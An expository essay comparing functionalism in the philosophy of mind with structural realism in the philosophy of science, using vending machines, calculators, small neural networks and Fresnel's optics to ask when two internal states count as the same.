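# Functionalism, structural realism and when two internal states are the same

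## What does it mean to identify a mental state by what it does?

Functionalism, a doctrine in the philosophy of mind, holds that a mental state such as a pain or a belief is defined by what causes it and what it causes. Its identity does not depend on what it is made of or how a brain or a machine encodes it. Structural realism, a doctrine in the philosophy of science, holds that science captures the relations among things better than the things themselves or, in a stronger version, that the world consists of relations more than of the things related. Both doctrines identify something by its place in a pattern of relations. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now face a practical version of the same problem, because they want to know when an internal state of one network counts as the same as an internal state of another.

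Pain is the usual starting example. Pains differ in strength, location and cause, and occur in different people and probably in different species. *What Is Functionalism?* (Block 2007) presents functionalism and its rivals as competing answers to the question of what all pains have in common that makes them pains.

### Behaviour, brain or role

According to logical behaviourism, which arose in the 1930s, pains have behaviour in common. On this view, a statement about someone's mind is a statement about what the person does or would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of translating "Henry has a toothache" as "Henry is disposed to moan and rub his jaw". The view doesn't appeal to hidden inner states, and it explains how children can learn the word "pain" from adults who cannot show them a pain.

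The translations face a problem because behaviour depends on several mental states at once. Block points out that someone who wants an ice-cream cone will reach for the one on offer only if she believes that it is ice cream and not axle grease, and only if she does not care more about losing weight. A full translation of "she wants an ice cream" therefore has to mention beliefs and other desires, which the behaviourist set out to translate away.

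Putnam (1968), in *Brains and Behaviour*, added a case in which the behaviour is missing altogether. He imagined a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when they are in pain. They dislike pain as much as anyone, but admit to it only in pleasant, even voices. He then supposed that after millions of years their children are born with the same self-control, so that nobody ever shows an untrained pain response. He argued that it would be absurd to conclude that these people cannot feel pain. He thought behaviourists had confused a cause with its effects, and he compared pain with polio. Doctors knew polio by its symptoms before anyone found the virus, and afterwards they said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. The word had always referred to whatever normally caused the symptoms. Similarly, pain is the normal cause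 of wincing and groaning, not a construction out of them.

If pain is an inner cause, the brain is the obvious place to look for it. The identity theory holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. Smart, in *Sensations and brain processes* (1959), claimed that a sensation is strictly identical to a brain process, just as lightning is an electric discharge. Putnam, in *The nature of mental states* (1975, first published in 1967), rejected the common objection that people know when they are in pain without knowing anything about their brains. People also know that a stove is hot without knowing anything about molecules, even though temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. He considered the identity theory a meaningful scientific hypothesis, but thought it was probably false.

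Putnam argued from the range of animals that feel pain. An identity theorist has to name a physical and chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that could not occur in a creature incapable of pain. Putnam conceded that such a state might exist. Octopus and mammal eyes have almost the same structure although they evolved separately from different kinds of cells, and the same physical basis for pain might also have evolved more than once. But the identity theory covers every mental state, so it is false if even one, such as hunger, has a different physical basis in octopuses and mammals. An identity theorist could still define "the mammal state or the octopus state" as one physical state, but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc.

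Philosophers call this the argument from multiple realization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives it two premises. The first is that some mental kinds can each be realized by different physical kinds, and the second is that a mental kind that can be realized in this way is not identical to any one of those physical kinds. It follows that some mental kinds are not identical to any single physical kind. The argument is valid, so critics have to dispute a premise. David Lewis replied that pain might be one brain state in humans and another in molluscs, and later critics have doubted that such different animals share a mental state. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that a state such as hunger would turn out to have different physical realizations in different species, but he offered no measurements of octopus brains.

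Functionalism treats mental states as inner causes without tying them to one kind of tissue. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's deliberately simple version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. This pattern of causes and effects is the state's causal role, which this report later defines formally. The physical state that occupies the role in a particular creature is its realizer. The realizer of pain might be one state of neurons in humans and a different one in octopuses.

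A carburettor is anything that mixes petrol with air and sends the mixture on to the ignition chamber, and Block notes that one type of object may do this in a Mercedes and another in a Ford. He also identifies two differences between functionalism and behaviourism. Functionalists treat pain as a real cause of wincing, whereas behaviourists treated it as only a tendency to wince. Functionalists also define pain partly by its links to other mental states, so the super-spartans pose no difficulty for them, because their pain still produces distress and a desire for relief, even though a stronger desire keeps them from screaming.

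### What can match in two calculators

Two systems can match in behaviour, causal role, content or representational form. A pair of pocket calculators shows how these four differ. Both add whole numbers correctly. The binary calculator stores a number in a row of cells worth 8, 4, 2 and 1, each on or off. The decimal calculator stores each digit in a ring of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, with exactly one cell on.

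| Digit | Binary calculator | Decimal calculator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0110 | 0000001000 |
| 7 | 0111 | 0000000100 |
| 8 | 1000 | 0000000010 |

The two calculators show the same total for any two numbers a user keys in. Leaving speed aside, a user who can only press keys and read the display cannot tell them apart. This is input-output equivalence, and it can hold between systems that differ greatly inside. In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam describes two animals with all their motor nerves cut. Neither can do anything, so their behaviour matches perfectly, but if only one has intact pain fibres, only that one feels pain.

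The causal role of an inner state includes its effects on other inner states as well as on the display. In both calculators, pressing 7 produces a state that combines with the next number to produce the total. If a technician changes the stored 7 to a 3 in each machine just before the user adds 5, both will show 8 instead of 12. At this level of description, the states that store the 7 have the same causal role in both machines.

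A more detailed description shows a difference between the two calculators. To add 7 and 5, the binary calculator adds 0111 and 0101 column by column, carrying three times to get 1100. The decimal calculator writes 2 and carries once. The decimal machine carries when a column totals ten or more, while the binary machine carries at two or more, so neither has an inner state with quite the same role as the other's carry. Whether two systems share a causal role therefore depends partly on how finely they are described.

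Content is what a representation is about. Both stored states stand for the number seven. Content may also differ when the mechanism is the same. If a shopkeeper uses a calculator to total pence and a warehouse clerk uses an identical one to total kilograms, the same pattern of cells stands for seven pence in the shop and seven kilograms in the warehouse. Philosophers disagree about what gives a physical state its content. A functionalist can say that its causal role does, if that role includes connections to things outside the machine.

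The physical or computational item that carries a content is its vehicle, here a row or a ring of cells. Representational form is how the vehicle encodes the content, and it determines a geometry of similarities between vehicles. If similarity is measured by counting the cells that differ, 7 in the binary calculator is much closer to 6, which differs from it in one cell, than to 8, which differs in all four. In the decimal calculator any two digits differ in exactly two cells, so 7 is equally far from 6 and 8. These distances have no effect on any total.

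### How neural networks encode the same information differently

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, a number attached to that connection, and adds the results. Most networks then apply another simple operation, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Weights normally stay fixed while a network is in use, but activations change with every input. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation as a table of its activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron.

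A training algorithm usually starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Training ordinarily evaluates only the outputs, so the hidden units can encode information in any way that leads to the right answer.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how much freedom this leaves. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and it adds the inputs. In one version, the copying network, each hidden unit copies a different input and the output unit adds the copies. Inputs of 7 and 5 give hidden activations of 7 and 5 and an output of 12. In another version, the summing network, one hidden unit adds the inputs, the other copies the second input, and the output unit reads only the sum. The same inputs give hidden activations of 12 and 5, and again an output of 12.

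The two networks give the same output for every pair of inputs. In the copying network, the first input, 7, is the activation of a single hidden unit, but in the summing network it can be recovered only by subtracting one unit's activation from the other's, 12 − 5. The units also have different causal roles. If an experimenter sets the second hidden unit to 0, the copying network's output falls from 12 to 7, while the summing network's output stays at 12.

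This is an instance of a general fact about networks that only multiply and add. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study networks with two sets of weights, W₁ and W₂. An input x produces the hidden activations h = W₁x and the output W₂W₁x. Let Q be any change of coordinates for the hidden layer that can be undone by an inverse, Q⁻¹. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, the hidden activations change from h to Qh, but Q⁻¹ and Q cancel in the product, so the output is still W₂W₁x. In the adding example, Q turns the pair (7, 5) into (12, 5).

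Braun and colleagues used this freedom to choose weights that arrange a network's hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still solves its task as well as any network of its kind can. One representation can also serve different functions. For example, a network that subtracts could use the hidden layer of the copying network unchanged. But among the solutions with the smallest overall weights, the hidden representations can differ only by rotations and reflections, which preserve the distances and angles between them. Requiring the network to tolerate small disturbances to its weights also pushes it towards representations that reflect the task.

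Ordinary training produces such differences without anyone designing them. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones so far in a sequence was odd or even. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry activations forward. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then copied the activations of selected hidden units from one run of a network into another run of the same network, and looked for the smallest set of units that made the answer follow the copied activations more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. These counts depend on the threshold. They measure only how many units carry the information, so a more abstract description might still fit all 30 networks.

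### "Functional" in philosophy and in machine learning

The word "functional" has a weaker meaning in much of this literature than in philosophy. Klabunde and colleagues use "functional similarity" for agreement between the outputs of two networks and "representational similarity" for agreement between their activations. The two calculators are functionally the same in this sense, and so are the copying network and the summing network. Matching outputs are not enough for a functionalist about the mind, who counts the relations among inner states as part of what makes each state what it is. Comparing outputs alone is closer to behaviourism.

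The two meanings are easy to confuse. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) criticise the claims made for Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million human decisions from psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, but the critics reply that matching outputs need not come from the same mechanism, since aeroplanes and birds both fly, but by quite different mechanisms. They call relying on matching outputs "functionalist". Yet in their summary of Putnam's view, two states are of the same type only if they also stand in the same relations to other mental states. Their objection therefore counts against inferring a shared mechanism from matching outputs, an inference that Putnam's functionalism does not justify.

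Putnam thought that similar behaviour in two systems gives some reason to suspect a similar functional organization, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. But evidence that two states are the same does not establish what makes them the same. Two networks may give the same answers while their hidden states differ in form, causal role or both, and people may still describe those states as carrying the same content. Is it sameness of output, form, causal role or content that makes two internal states the same state?

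## How can a causal role define a mental state?

A functionalist definition of pain mentions beliefs, desires and anxiety, and the definitions of those states mention other mental states, including pain. The definitions therefore seem circular. Functionalists avoid the circularity by defining all the states of a system at once, which a machine with only two states can illustrate.

### A machine with two states

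Block's example is a machine that sells drinks for ten cents and accepts only nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). It has two internal states, S1 and S2. Its machine table gives the output and the next state for every combination of coin and current state.

| Coin | In S1 | In S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | nothing; go to S2 | a drink; go to S1 |
| Dime | a drink; stay in S1 | a drink and a nickel; go to S1 |

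The first nickel moves the machine from S1 to S2, which is in effect a credit of five cents. A second nickel releases a drink and returns the machine to S1. If the second coin is a dime instead, the machine gives a drink and five cents in change.

Neither state can be completely defined in terms of coins and drinks alone. Suppose someone defines S1 as the state in which a nickel produces nothing and a dime produces a drink. A broken machine that keeps nickels without crediting them always fits this definition, but it is never in S1, because from S1 a second nickel buys a drink. The definition has to add that a nickel puts the machine into S2. Similarly, defining S2 as the state in which a nickel produces a drink and a dime produces a drink and a nickel is not enough, because that also fits a machine that always sells drinks for five cents. The definition has to add that either coin returns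 the machine to S1.

### Turning the table into a definition

In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to state a scientific theory without the new names that it introduces. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, turned Ramsey's technique into a method for defining those names. For the drinks machine the theory is simply the table, written as four sentences about S1 and S2. Ramsey's technique puts the variable x in place of S1 and y in place of S2, and adds an opening phrase:

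There are states x and y such that

- a nickel in x produces nothing and leads to y,
- a dime in x produces a drink and leads back to x,
- a nickel in y produces a drink and leads to x, and
- a dime in y produces a drink and a nickel and leads to x.

This is the Ramsey sentence of the table. If R(x, y) stands for the four clauses together and ∃ for "there is", the sentence is ∃x∃y R(x, y). It asserts that the machine has two states related in this way, without naming them. One more clause gives a definition of each state:

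- A machine is in S1 if and only if ∃x∃y [R(x, y) and the machine is in x].
- A machine is in S2 if and only if ∃x∃y [R(x, y) and the machine is in y].

Neither "S1" nor "S2" appears to the right of "if and only if". That side contains only logical terms, "produces", "leads to", and words for coins, drinks and states in general. Each definition still includes the whole table, so it keeps the link between the two states, but a reader can understand either name without first understanding the other. The causal role of S1 is the condition ∃y R(z, y), and a state z that meets this condition in a particular machine is a realizer of S1.

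The lecture notes *Common-Sense Functionalism* give a practical reason why the mutual dependence is harmless. Someone can open the machine and find out what the states are. Suppose a mechanic finds a lever that is either up or down. She tries "lever up" for x and "lever down" for y, and all four clauses are true. If she swaps them, the first clause is false, because a nickel produces a drink when the lever is down. So the lever's being up realizes S1 in this machine, though in another machine a voltage might.

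Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, compares defining a mental state by its causal role to a detective's account of a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and describes what each of them did. The listeners have never heard these names before, but they can work out what the names mean from the story. If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

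Lewis's definition is stricter than the pair above because it includes the words "no other". He defines S1 and S2 as the first and second members of the only pair of states that satisfies the table. In general, let T be a theory that introduces a list of new names t, and let ι stand for "the only". His definition is then t = ιx T[x]. The theory's other words are old terms, meaning any words people already understood. They don't have to refer to observable things.

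A machine with four states shows why Lewis asked for uniqueness.

| Coin | In S1 | In S2 | In S3 | In S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel | nothing; go to S2 | a drink; go to S3 | nothing; go to S4 | a drink; go to S1 |
| Dime | a drink; stay in S1 | a drink and a nickel; go to S3 | a drink; stay in S3 | a drink and a nickel; go to S1 |

This machine looks the same to a customer as the two-state machine, but internally it alternates between two pairs of states. Swapping the names S1 and S3, and also S2 and S4, throughout the table leaves the table unchanged. Any four physical states that satisfy it therefore do so under two different assignments of the names, and nothing in the table determines which state is S1 and which is S3. On Lewis's account, the names then refer to nothing. Rudolf Carnap, whose treatment of theoretical terms Lewis was revising, let them refer to one of the realizations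 without settling which. Lewis thought that scientists could reasonably hope for theories with only one realization. That hope is weaker for systems with repeated parts. In a neural network, two hidden units with identical incoming and outgoing weights have the same role, and no theory that mentions only those connections can distinguish them.

Ordinary theories are also rarely exactly true. The detective might say Y was in the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, but nobody would conclude from this mistake that Y does not exist. Lewis therefore lets the names refer to whatever comes closest to satisfying the theory, as long as it comes close enough and nothing else comes equally close. "Phlogiston", the substance supposedly released in burning, refers to nothing because nothing comes close enough to satisfying the theory that describes it.

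Block offers a deliberately silly theory of pain in which pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes a wrinkled brow. According to this theory, someone is in pain if there are states x and y such that pin pricks cause x, x causes y and loud noises, y causes a wrinkled brow, and the person is in x. Someone is worried if there are such states and the person is in y. A serious theory would apply the same method to hundreds of clauses.

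Functionalist definitions eliminate mental words but keep the words for inputs and outputs, as Block notes in *Troubles with Functionalism*. Causal words also keep their ordinary meaning. Without words whose meanings are already fixed, the method would face the mathematician Max Newman's objection that a purely structural description gives almost no information about the world.

### Where the defining theory comes from

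The method works for any theory of the mind, so functionalists must choose one. Machine functionalism, which Putnam developed in the 1960s, uses a machine table as its theory, usually one that gives probabilities for the next state and the output. This makes the definitions precise, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a machine-table state is a total state of the system. The drinks machine is in only one state at a time, S1 or S2, but a person can be hungry, in pain and convinced that it is raining all at once. Ten mental states that could each be present or absent independently would give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, total states, and the table would have no separate entry for pain. A Ramsey sentence can define states that occur together, which is one reason most later functionalists prefer it.

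Analytic functionalism takes the theory from common sense. Lewis suggests collecting all the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and movements affect one another, along with others such as "toothache is a kind of pain". A platitude qualifies only if everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. Since some may be wrong, his theory requires only that most of them hold. He admits that it is a myth that people invented mental words as terms of a theory, but his hypothesis is that the words mean what they would have meant if the myth were true. As evidence, he mentions that the platitudes seem true by definition, which would also explain why many philosophers had found behaviourism plausible. He adds that he has not tested the hypothesis. It implies that if most of the platitudes were false, there would be no pains or beliefs.

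Psychofunctionalism takes the theory from scientific psychology. Jerry Fodor's example is the decay of memory traces, a process that psychologists posit to explain forgetting and that stress or emotion can affect. Any process with the right effects counts as trace decay, whatever its chemistry. A scientific theory can separate states that common sense treats as one, such as depression and listlessness, and can drop states for which there is no evidence. But it may define pain by details that only human beings share. If it departs far enough from common sense, critics can also object that it no longer describes the states it was meant to define. In a later encyclopedia entry, Block says that analytic functionalists aim to capture the ordinary concept of pain, while psychofunctionalists aim to discover the scientific nature of what the word refers to.

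### Is pain the role or the state that fills it?

The definitions so far don't settle what the word "pain" names. Role functionalists say pain is the property of having some state or other that fills the pain role. Realizer functionalists say it is the state that fills the role, which in humans would be a state of the nervous system. Philosophers traditionally use the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, as a stand-in for this state.

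Lewis defended the realizer view, because it allowed him to derive the identity theory from a functionalist definition:

- Pain is the state that occupies role R, by the meaning of "pain".
- Neural state N is the state that occupies role R, by a discovery of physiology.
- Therefore pain is neural state N.

Earlier identity theorists had defended such identities as the simplest hypothesis. Lewis argued that the final step does not depend on simplicity. Once the mechanic knows that only the lever satisfies the table, it follows that S1 is the lever's being up. Lewis notes in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* that the account of the machine's workings must therefore also rule out a second set of states that obeys the same table.

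Pain might still be one state in humans and another in other creatures. Lewis compared "pain" to a description such as "the winning number", which, in Block's illustration, picks out 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. Winning numbers need not have anything arithmetical in common. Lewis also accepted that *having pain*, as opposed to pain, is the same property in every creature, namely being in a state with the right role. Block concludes that Lewis and the role functionalists agree that what all pains have in common is a causal role. They disagree about whether "pain" names that role or the state that fills it.

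Lewis tested his view in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980). Alter, Howell and Kind explain in *Mad Pain Martian Pain* that the puzzle for a physicalist is to allow both for pain without its typical causal role and for pain in creatures physically unlike humans. Lewis's Martian reacts to injury as people do, but has a hydraulic mind. When someone pinches his skin, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid, which makes him groan and try to stop the pinching. His pain is a problem for a theory that defines pain only in terms of neurons. Lewis's madman has a human brain, but moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes his pain, and the pain turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers. He has no wish to prevent it, so a theory that defines pain only by its causal role has trouble counting his state as pain.

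Lewis's solution was to make the role relative to a population. Someone is in pain if he is in the state that typically fills the pain role in the appropriate population. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that fills the role in human beings generally, though not in him. The Martian is in pain because his cavities fill the role in Martians. Lewis adds that a theory of what makes a state pain is also a theory of how that state feels, so on his account the madman's state also feels like pain.

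On Lewis's account, which state something is in depends on the causal role that state fills across a population, rather than on its causes and effects in one individual. Suppose that a loose wire in one drinks machine causes a nickel to release a drink when the lever is up. The machine is still in S1, because the raised lever fills the S1 role in other machines of the same model. The result depends on which population is chosen, and Lewis's criteria for choosing it can conflict. They include whether the creature belongs to the population, whether it would be exceptional there, and whether the population is a natural kind. Lewis accepted that, on his account, a creature that is mad, alien and the only one of its kind cannot be in pain.

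### Does the role cause anything?

Role functionalists can say that the Martian and the human share one mental state, which was the original attraction of functionalism. But they then need to explain how that shared state causes anything. Jaegwon Kim developed the difficulty from the late 1980s onwards, and philosophers call it the causal exclusion argument. Suppose that someone stubs a toe, is in pain and winces, and that neural state N realizes the pain. The argument has four premises:

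- Pain is not identical to N.
- Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. For the wince, this is N together with the normal condition of the body.
- An event with one sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless it is overdetermined, as when two bullets reach a victim's heart together.
- Wincing is not overdetermined in this way every time someone is in pain.

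It follows that pain does not cause the wince. This conclusion is awkward for functionalists, who had claimed against behaviourists that pain is a real cause of behaviour. The definition of pain makes the problem worse, because if pain is the property of having a state that causes wincing, then "he winced because he was in pain" comes close to "he winced because he was in a state that causes wincing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same problem arises for dispositions in general. When a fragile glass breaks, the molecular structure that makes it fragile, rather than the fragility itself, seems to cause the break.

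Realizer functionalists reject the premise that pain is not identical to N. If human pain is N, there is only one cause, so neither pain nor N can exclude the other. This is the simplest reply, and Kim's own position was close to it. But the human and the Martian then no longer share a state that explains their behaviour. They share only the property of having pain, and if the exclusion argument is right, that property doesn't cause their behaviour. We would therefore need two explanations of why both withdraw from a flame, one about neurons and one about fluid.

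Stephen Yablo, in "Mental Causation" (1992), replied that a cause should be proportional to its effect, containing enough detail to bring the effect about and no more. In his example, a pigeon named Sophie, who has learned to peck at anything red, is shown a scarlet triangle and pecks. She would also have pecked at a crimson one, so scarlet is more specific than the effect requires, and the triangle's being red is a better candidate for the cause. Being scarlet is one way of being red, so the two are not separate causes, as two bullets striking the same victim would be. In the same way, Yablo argued, having N is one way of being in pain, and the person would still have winced if a different realizer had been present.

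The pigeon example makes it plausible that a general property can be a cause even when a more specific one is present. The comparison with pain is less secure, because scarlet and crimson differ along the dimensions in which all colours differ, whereas a firing neuron and a cavity full of fluid have no obvious common dimension. Proportionality also depends on the effect. Pain may have the right amount of detail for the wince as such, but N would fit the exact sequence of muscle contractions better. Kim's defenders can also reply that Yablo has shown only which property best explains the pecking, and that being scarlet still caused it.

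An interventionist account of causation gives this idea a test. According to James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), X causes Y if some intervention that changes X would change Y, with other relevant factors held fixed. Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) used a related definition, on which X makes a difference to Y when Y would occur if X did and would not occur if X did not. They showed that the exclusion premise can be false of causes in this sense. Suppose that without N, another realizer would have taken its place and the person would still have winced. N then doesn't meet the second condition, but pain does if the person would not have winced without it. In such a case the role excludes the realizer as the difference-maker, the reverse of what Kim argued. In other cases, where a slightly different neural state would not have produced the wince, N does make a difference.

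The lever in the drinks machine illustrates the test. Suppose it counts as up at any angle above 45 degrees and now stands at 80. The next nickel will produce nothing. It would also have produced nothing with the lever at 79 degrees, so the lever's being at exactly 80 makes no difference. At 10 degrees the nickel would have released a drink, so the lever's being above 45 degrees does make a difference. But being above 45 degrees is itself a physical property, so the example supports choosing a coarse physical description over a fine one, but not yet choosing the role over every physical description. That would require the nearest alternative to N to be a realizer of a different physical kind, and a Martian cavity is not a near alternative to anything in a human head. Whether one person's pains vary enough from occasion to occasion to meet this requirement is a question for neuroscience.

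The phrase "other relevant factors held fixed" also causes trouble for Woodward's test, because nobody can change whether a person is in pain while keeping every physical realizer the same. Woodward answered that an experimenter need not hold fixed what necessarily changes along with the pain. Critics such as Michael Baumgartner replied that such an experiment cannot show whether the pain or its realizer produced the result. They are right, but the objection matters only if causation is something more than a pattern of differences, such as a transfer of energy. Kim thought it was, so the dispute about exclusion depends largely on what causation is.

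The definition does not depend on whether Kim is right, because the variables in a Ramsey sentence range over realizers, and everyone in the debate agrees that realizers have causes and effects. If he is right, role functionalists must give up the claim that pain itself makes people wince, but they can still define pain as the property of having a state that does.

### Comparing two systems

The method also gives a criterion for when two states are the same. Suppose two systems each satisfy a theory T, the first with states a₁ to aₙ and the second with states b₁ to bₙ. Then a₁ and b₁ are the same state relative to T because each occupies the first role, and likewise for the other pairs. The phrase "relative to T" is necessary because Block's formula defines pain relative to a psychological theory, and the result for the same two systems can differ under a different theory.

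The choice of input and output terms alone can change whether two states count as the same. *Common-Sense Functionalism* has a table of the same shape as Block's, for a machine that sells a drink for a dollar and takes 50-cent and one-dollar coins. If inputs are described as nickels and dimes, this machine's S1 does not match Block's S1, because a nickel has no effect on it. The two states match exactly if inputs are described only as coins worth half the price and coins worth the full price.

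The theory must also specify which internal differences count. In the four-state machine, S1 and S3 produce the same outputs for every later sequence of coins. If "being in S1 or S3" may count as one state and "being in S2 or S4" as another, the four-state machine satisfies the two-state table, and its S1 and S3 are both ways of being in the two-state machine's S1. If the theory requires four distinct states, the two-state machine has nothing that matches them. The two-state table is enough for a customer who only wants to know whether the machine owes her a nickel, but an engineer looking for a fault that affects every second sale needs the four-state table.

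Theories also change, and Lewis saw two ways to deal with this. One is to let "pain" take its meaning from the current theory. Each revision then alters the meaning a little, and two researchers with slightly different theories are not quite talking about the same state. The other is to let the word keep the meaning it had when people introduced it, but then competent speakers may not know what it means unless they know its history. Lewis thought both positions were defensible despite their drawbacks, and chose neither.

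## What is structural realism, and what does it share with functionalism?

Functionalists took Ramsey's technique from the philosophy of science. Structural realists also use it, to state what survives when scientists replace one theory with another. Modern structural realism comes from John Worrall's 1989 paper "Structural Realism: The Best of Both Worlds?", in which he tried to reconcile two arguments with opposing conclusions.

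The no-miracles argument, which Putnam stated in 1975, is that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle unless they were at least roughly true. Theories about things nobody can see lead to accurate predictions, including predictions of effects nobody had looked for. In 1818, for example, Siméon Poisson worked out that if Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light were right, a bright spot should appear at the centre of the shadow of a small round disc. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

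Larry Laudan (1981) drew the opposite lesson from the history of science. Fresnel thought light was a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid that filled all of space, and physicists no longer believe in any such solid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) presents Laudan's argument as an induction. Scientists rejected many successful theories in the past, and today's theories are no different in kind, so we should expect scientists to reject them too. Some philosophers consider this a fallacy of probabilistic reasoning. But the ether is a problem even without the induction. If a theory can succeed even though its central term refers to nothing, something other than its truth must explain its success, and the same thing might explain the success of current theories.

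One reply is that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along. Laudan objected that this makes reference trivial, because almost any term would then refer to whatever causes the effects it was meant to explain. Aristotle, for example, would have been referring to paths through curved spacetime when he discussed the natural motion of bodies. Worrall thought the dispute about reference missed the point, since two theories can share a word and still differ completely on what the world contains.

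### From Fresnel to Maxwell

Worrall looked at Fresnel's equations instead. When a beam of light meets a sheet of glass, part of it reflects and part of it refracts, entering the glass at a new angle. Let i be the angle between the incoming beam and a line at right angles to the surface, and r the corresponding angle for the refracted beam. Light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, and Fresnel divided the vibration into two components, one in the plane that contains the beams and one perpendicular to that plane. For each component, let I, R and X be the amplitudes of the incoming, reflected and refracted light. Leaving signs aside, Fresnel's equations are:

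| Component | Reflected, R/I | Refracted, X/I |
|---|---|---|
| In the plane | tan(i − r) / tan(i + r) | 2 sin r cos i / [sin(i + r) cos(i − r)] |
| Perpendicular | sin(i − r) / sin(i + r) | 2 sin r cos i / sin(i + r) |

The square of R/I is the fraction of the energy that the glass reflects. If light strikes ordinary glass at 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees, and the glass reflects about 9% of the perpendicular component but less than 1% of the component in the plane. At about 56 degrees, i and r add up to 90 degrees, so tan(i + r) becomes infinite and the glass reflects none of the component in the plane.

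The equations follow from two assumptions, which are simplest for the perpendicular component. The ether doesn't tear at the surface, so the vibrations on the two sides match:

I + R = X

No energy disappears at the surface, so what arrives minus what reflects equals what enters the glass:

(I² − R²) cos i = nX² cos r

Here n is the refractive index of the glass, which equals sin i / sin r. Dividing the second equation by the first gives (I − R) cos i = nX cos r. Replacing X with I + R and n with sin i / sin r then gives R/I = −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r). The minus sign means reflection reverses the vibration.

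In James Clerk Maxwell's theory, developed in the 1860s, light is a wave of electric and magnetic fields. Maxwell still hoped to find a mechanical ether beneath the fields, but later physicists abandoned the ether. Both of Fresnel's assumptions have counterparts in Maxwell's theory. The part of the electric field parallel to the surface is equally strong on both sides, and the energy flowing in a beam is proportional to n times the square of the field. If I, R and X now stand for strengths of the electric field, all of Fresnel's equations follow as before.

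Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what vibrates but right about the structure of light, which would explain why Fresnel's theory succeeded. If that structure survived when scientists abandoned the ether, the loss of the ether gives no reason to expect that they will reject the structure of current theories.

Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories share a Ramsey sentence: there is a quantity that vibrates across the beam, matches on both sides of the surface, and carries energy in proportion to n times its square. Saatsi (2005) comes close to functionalism when he discusses this case. He recommends realism about "success-fuelling multiply realised properties", which he presents as an alternative to both structural realism and standard realism. The comparison with pain is imperfect, though. Humans and octopuses may each have their own realizer of pain, but Fresnel and Maxwell proposed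 different candidates for a role that only one could fill, and Fresnel's candidate, the displacement of an elastic ether, never filled it.

### Less tidy changes of theory

As Worrall conceded, few changes of theory are this tidy. More often, the old equations survive only as approximations to the new ones. In Newton's mechanics, momentum is mass times velocity, mv. In special relativity, it is mv / √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. For the Earth, which orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, the two values differ by about five parts in a billion. For a particle at 90% of the speed of light, the relativistic value is 2.3 times Newton's. The two equations express different relations, so structural realists need an account of when two structures are approximately the same. Standard realists have similar difficulty defining approximate truth.

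Some structure also disappears. An elastic solid can carry compression waves as well as sideways vibrations, and the equations for compression waves in the ether have no successor in Maxwell's theory. A structural realist in 1850 would therefore have been wrong to trust all the equations of optics. She could have limited her trust to the equations that physicists needed for their successful predictions, but many standard realists already restrict their beliefs in this way.

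In other cases there are few equations to preserve. Chemists once explained burning as the release of phlogiston, but Antoine Lavoisier explained it as combination with oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both theories treat burning, breathing and the calcination of metals (heating them until they turn to powder) as the same kind of process, and the smelting of ore as the reverse. This continuity is real but much looser than the one between Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories.

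Bas van Fraassen, an empiricist, accepts that scientists accumulate knowledge of structure, but he believes only in the structure of what people can observe. Fresnel's equations can be tested by measuring angles and brightness, so their survival does little to refute him. The two assumptions behind the equations are better evidence for Worrall, because they concern amplitudes, which nobody observes directly.

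### Knowing only the structure

In *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, Frigg and Votsis (2011) define a structure as a set of objects together with a list of relations among them. Two structures are isomorphic if their objects can be paired one to one so that a relation holds among objects in one structure exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their partners in the other. Three people of different heights, ordered by "taller than", have the same structure as three books with different prices, ordered by "more expensive than".

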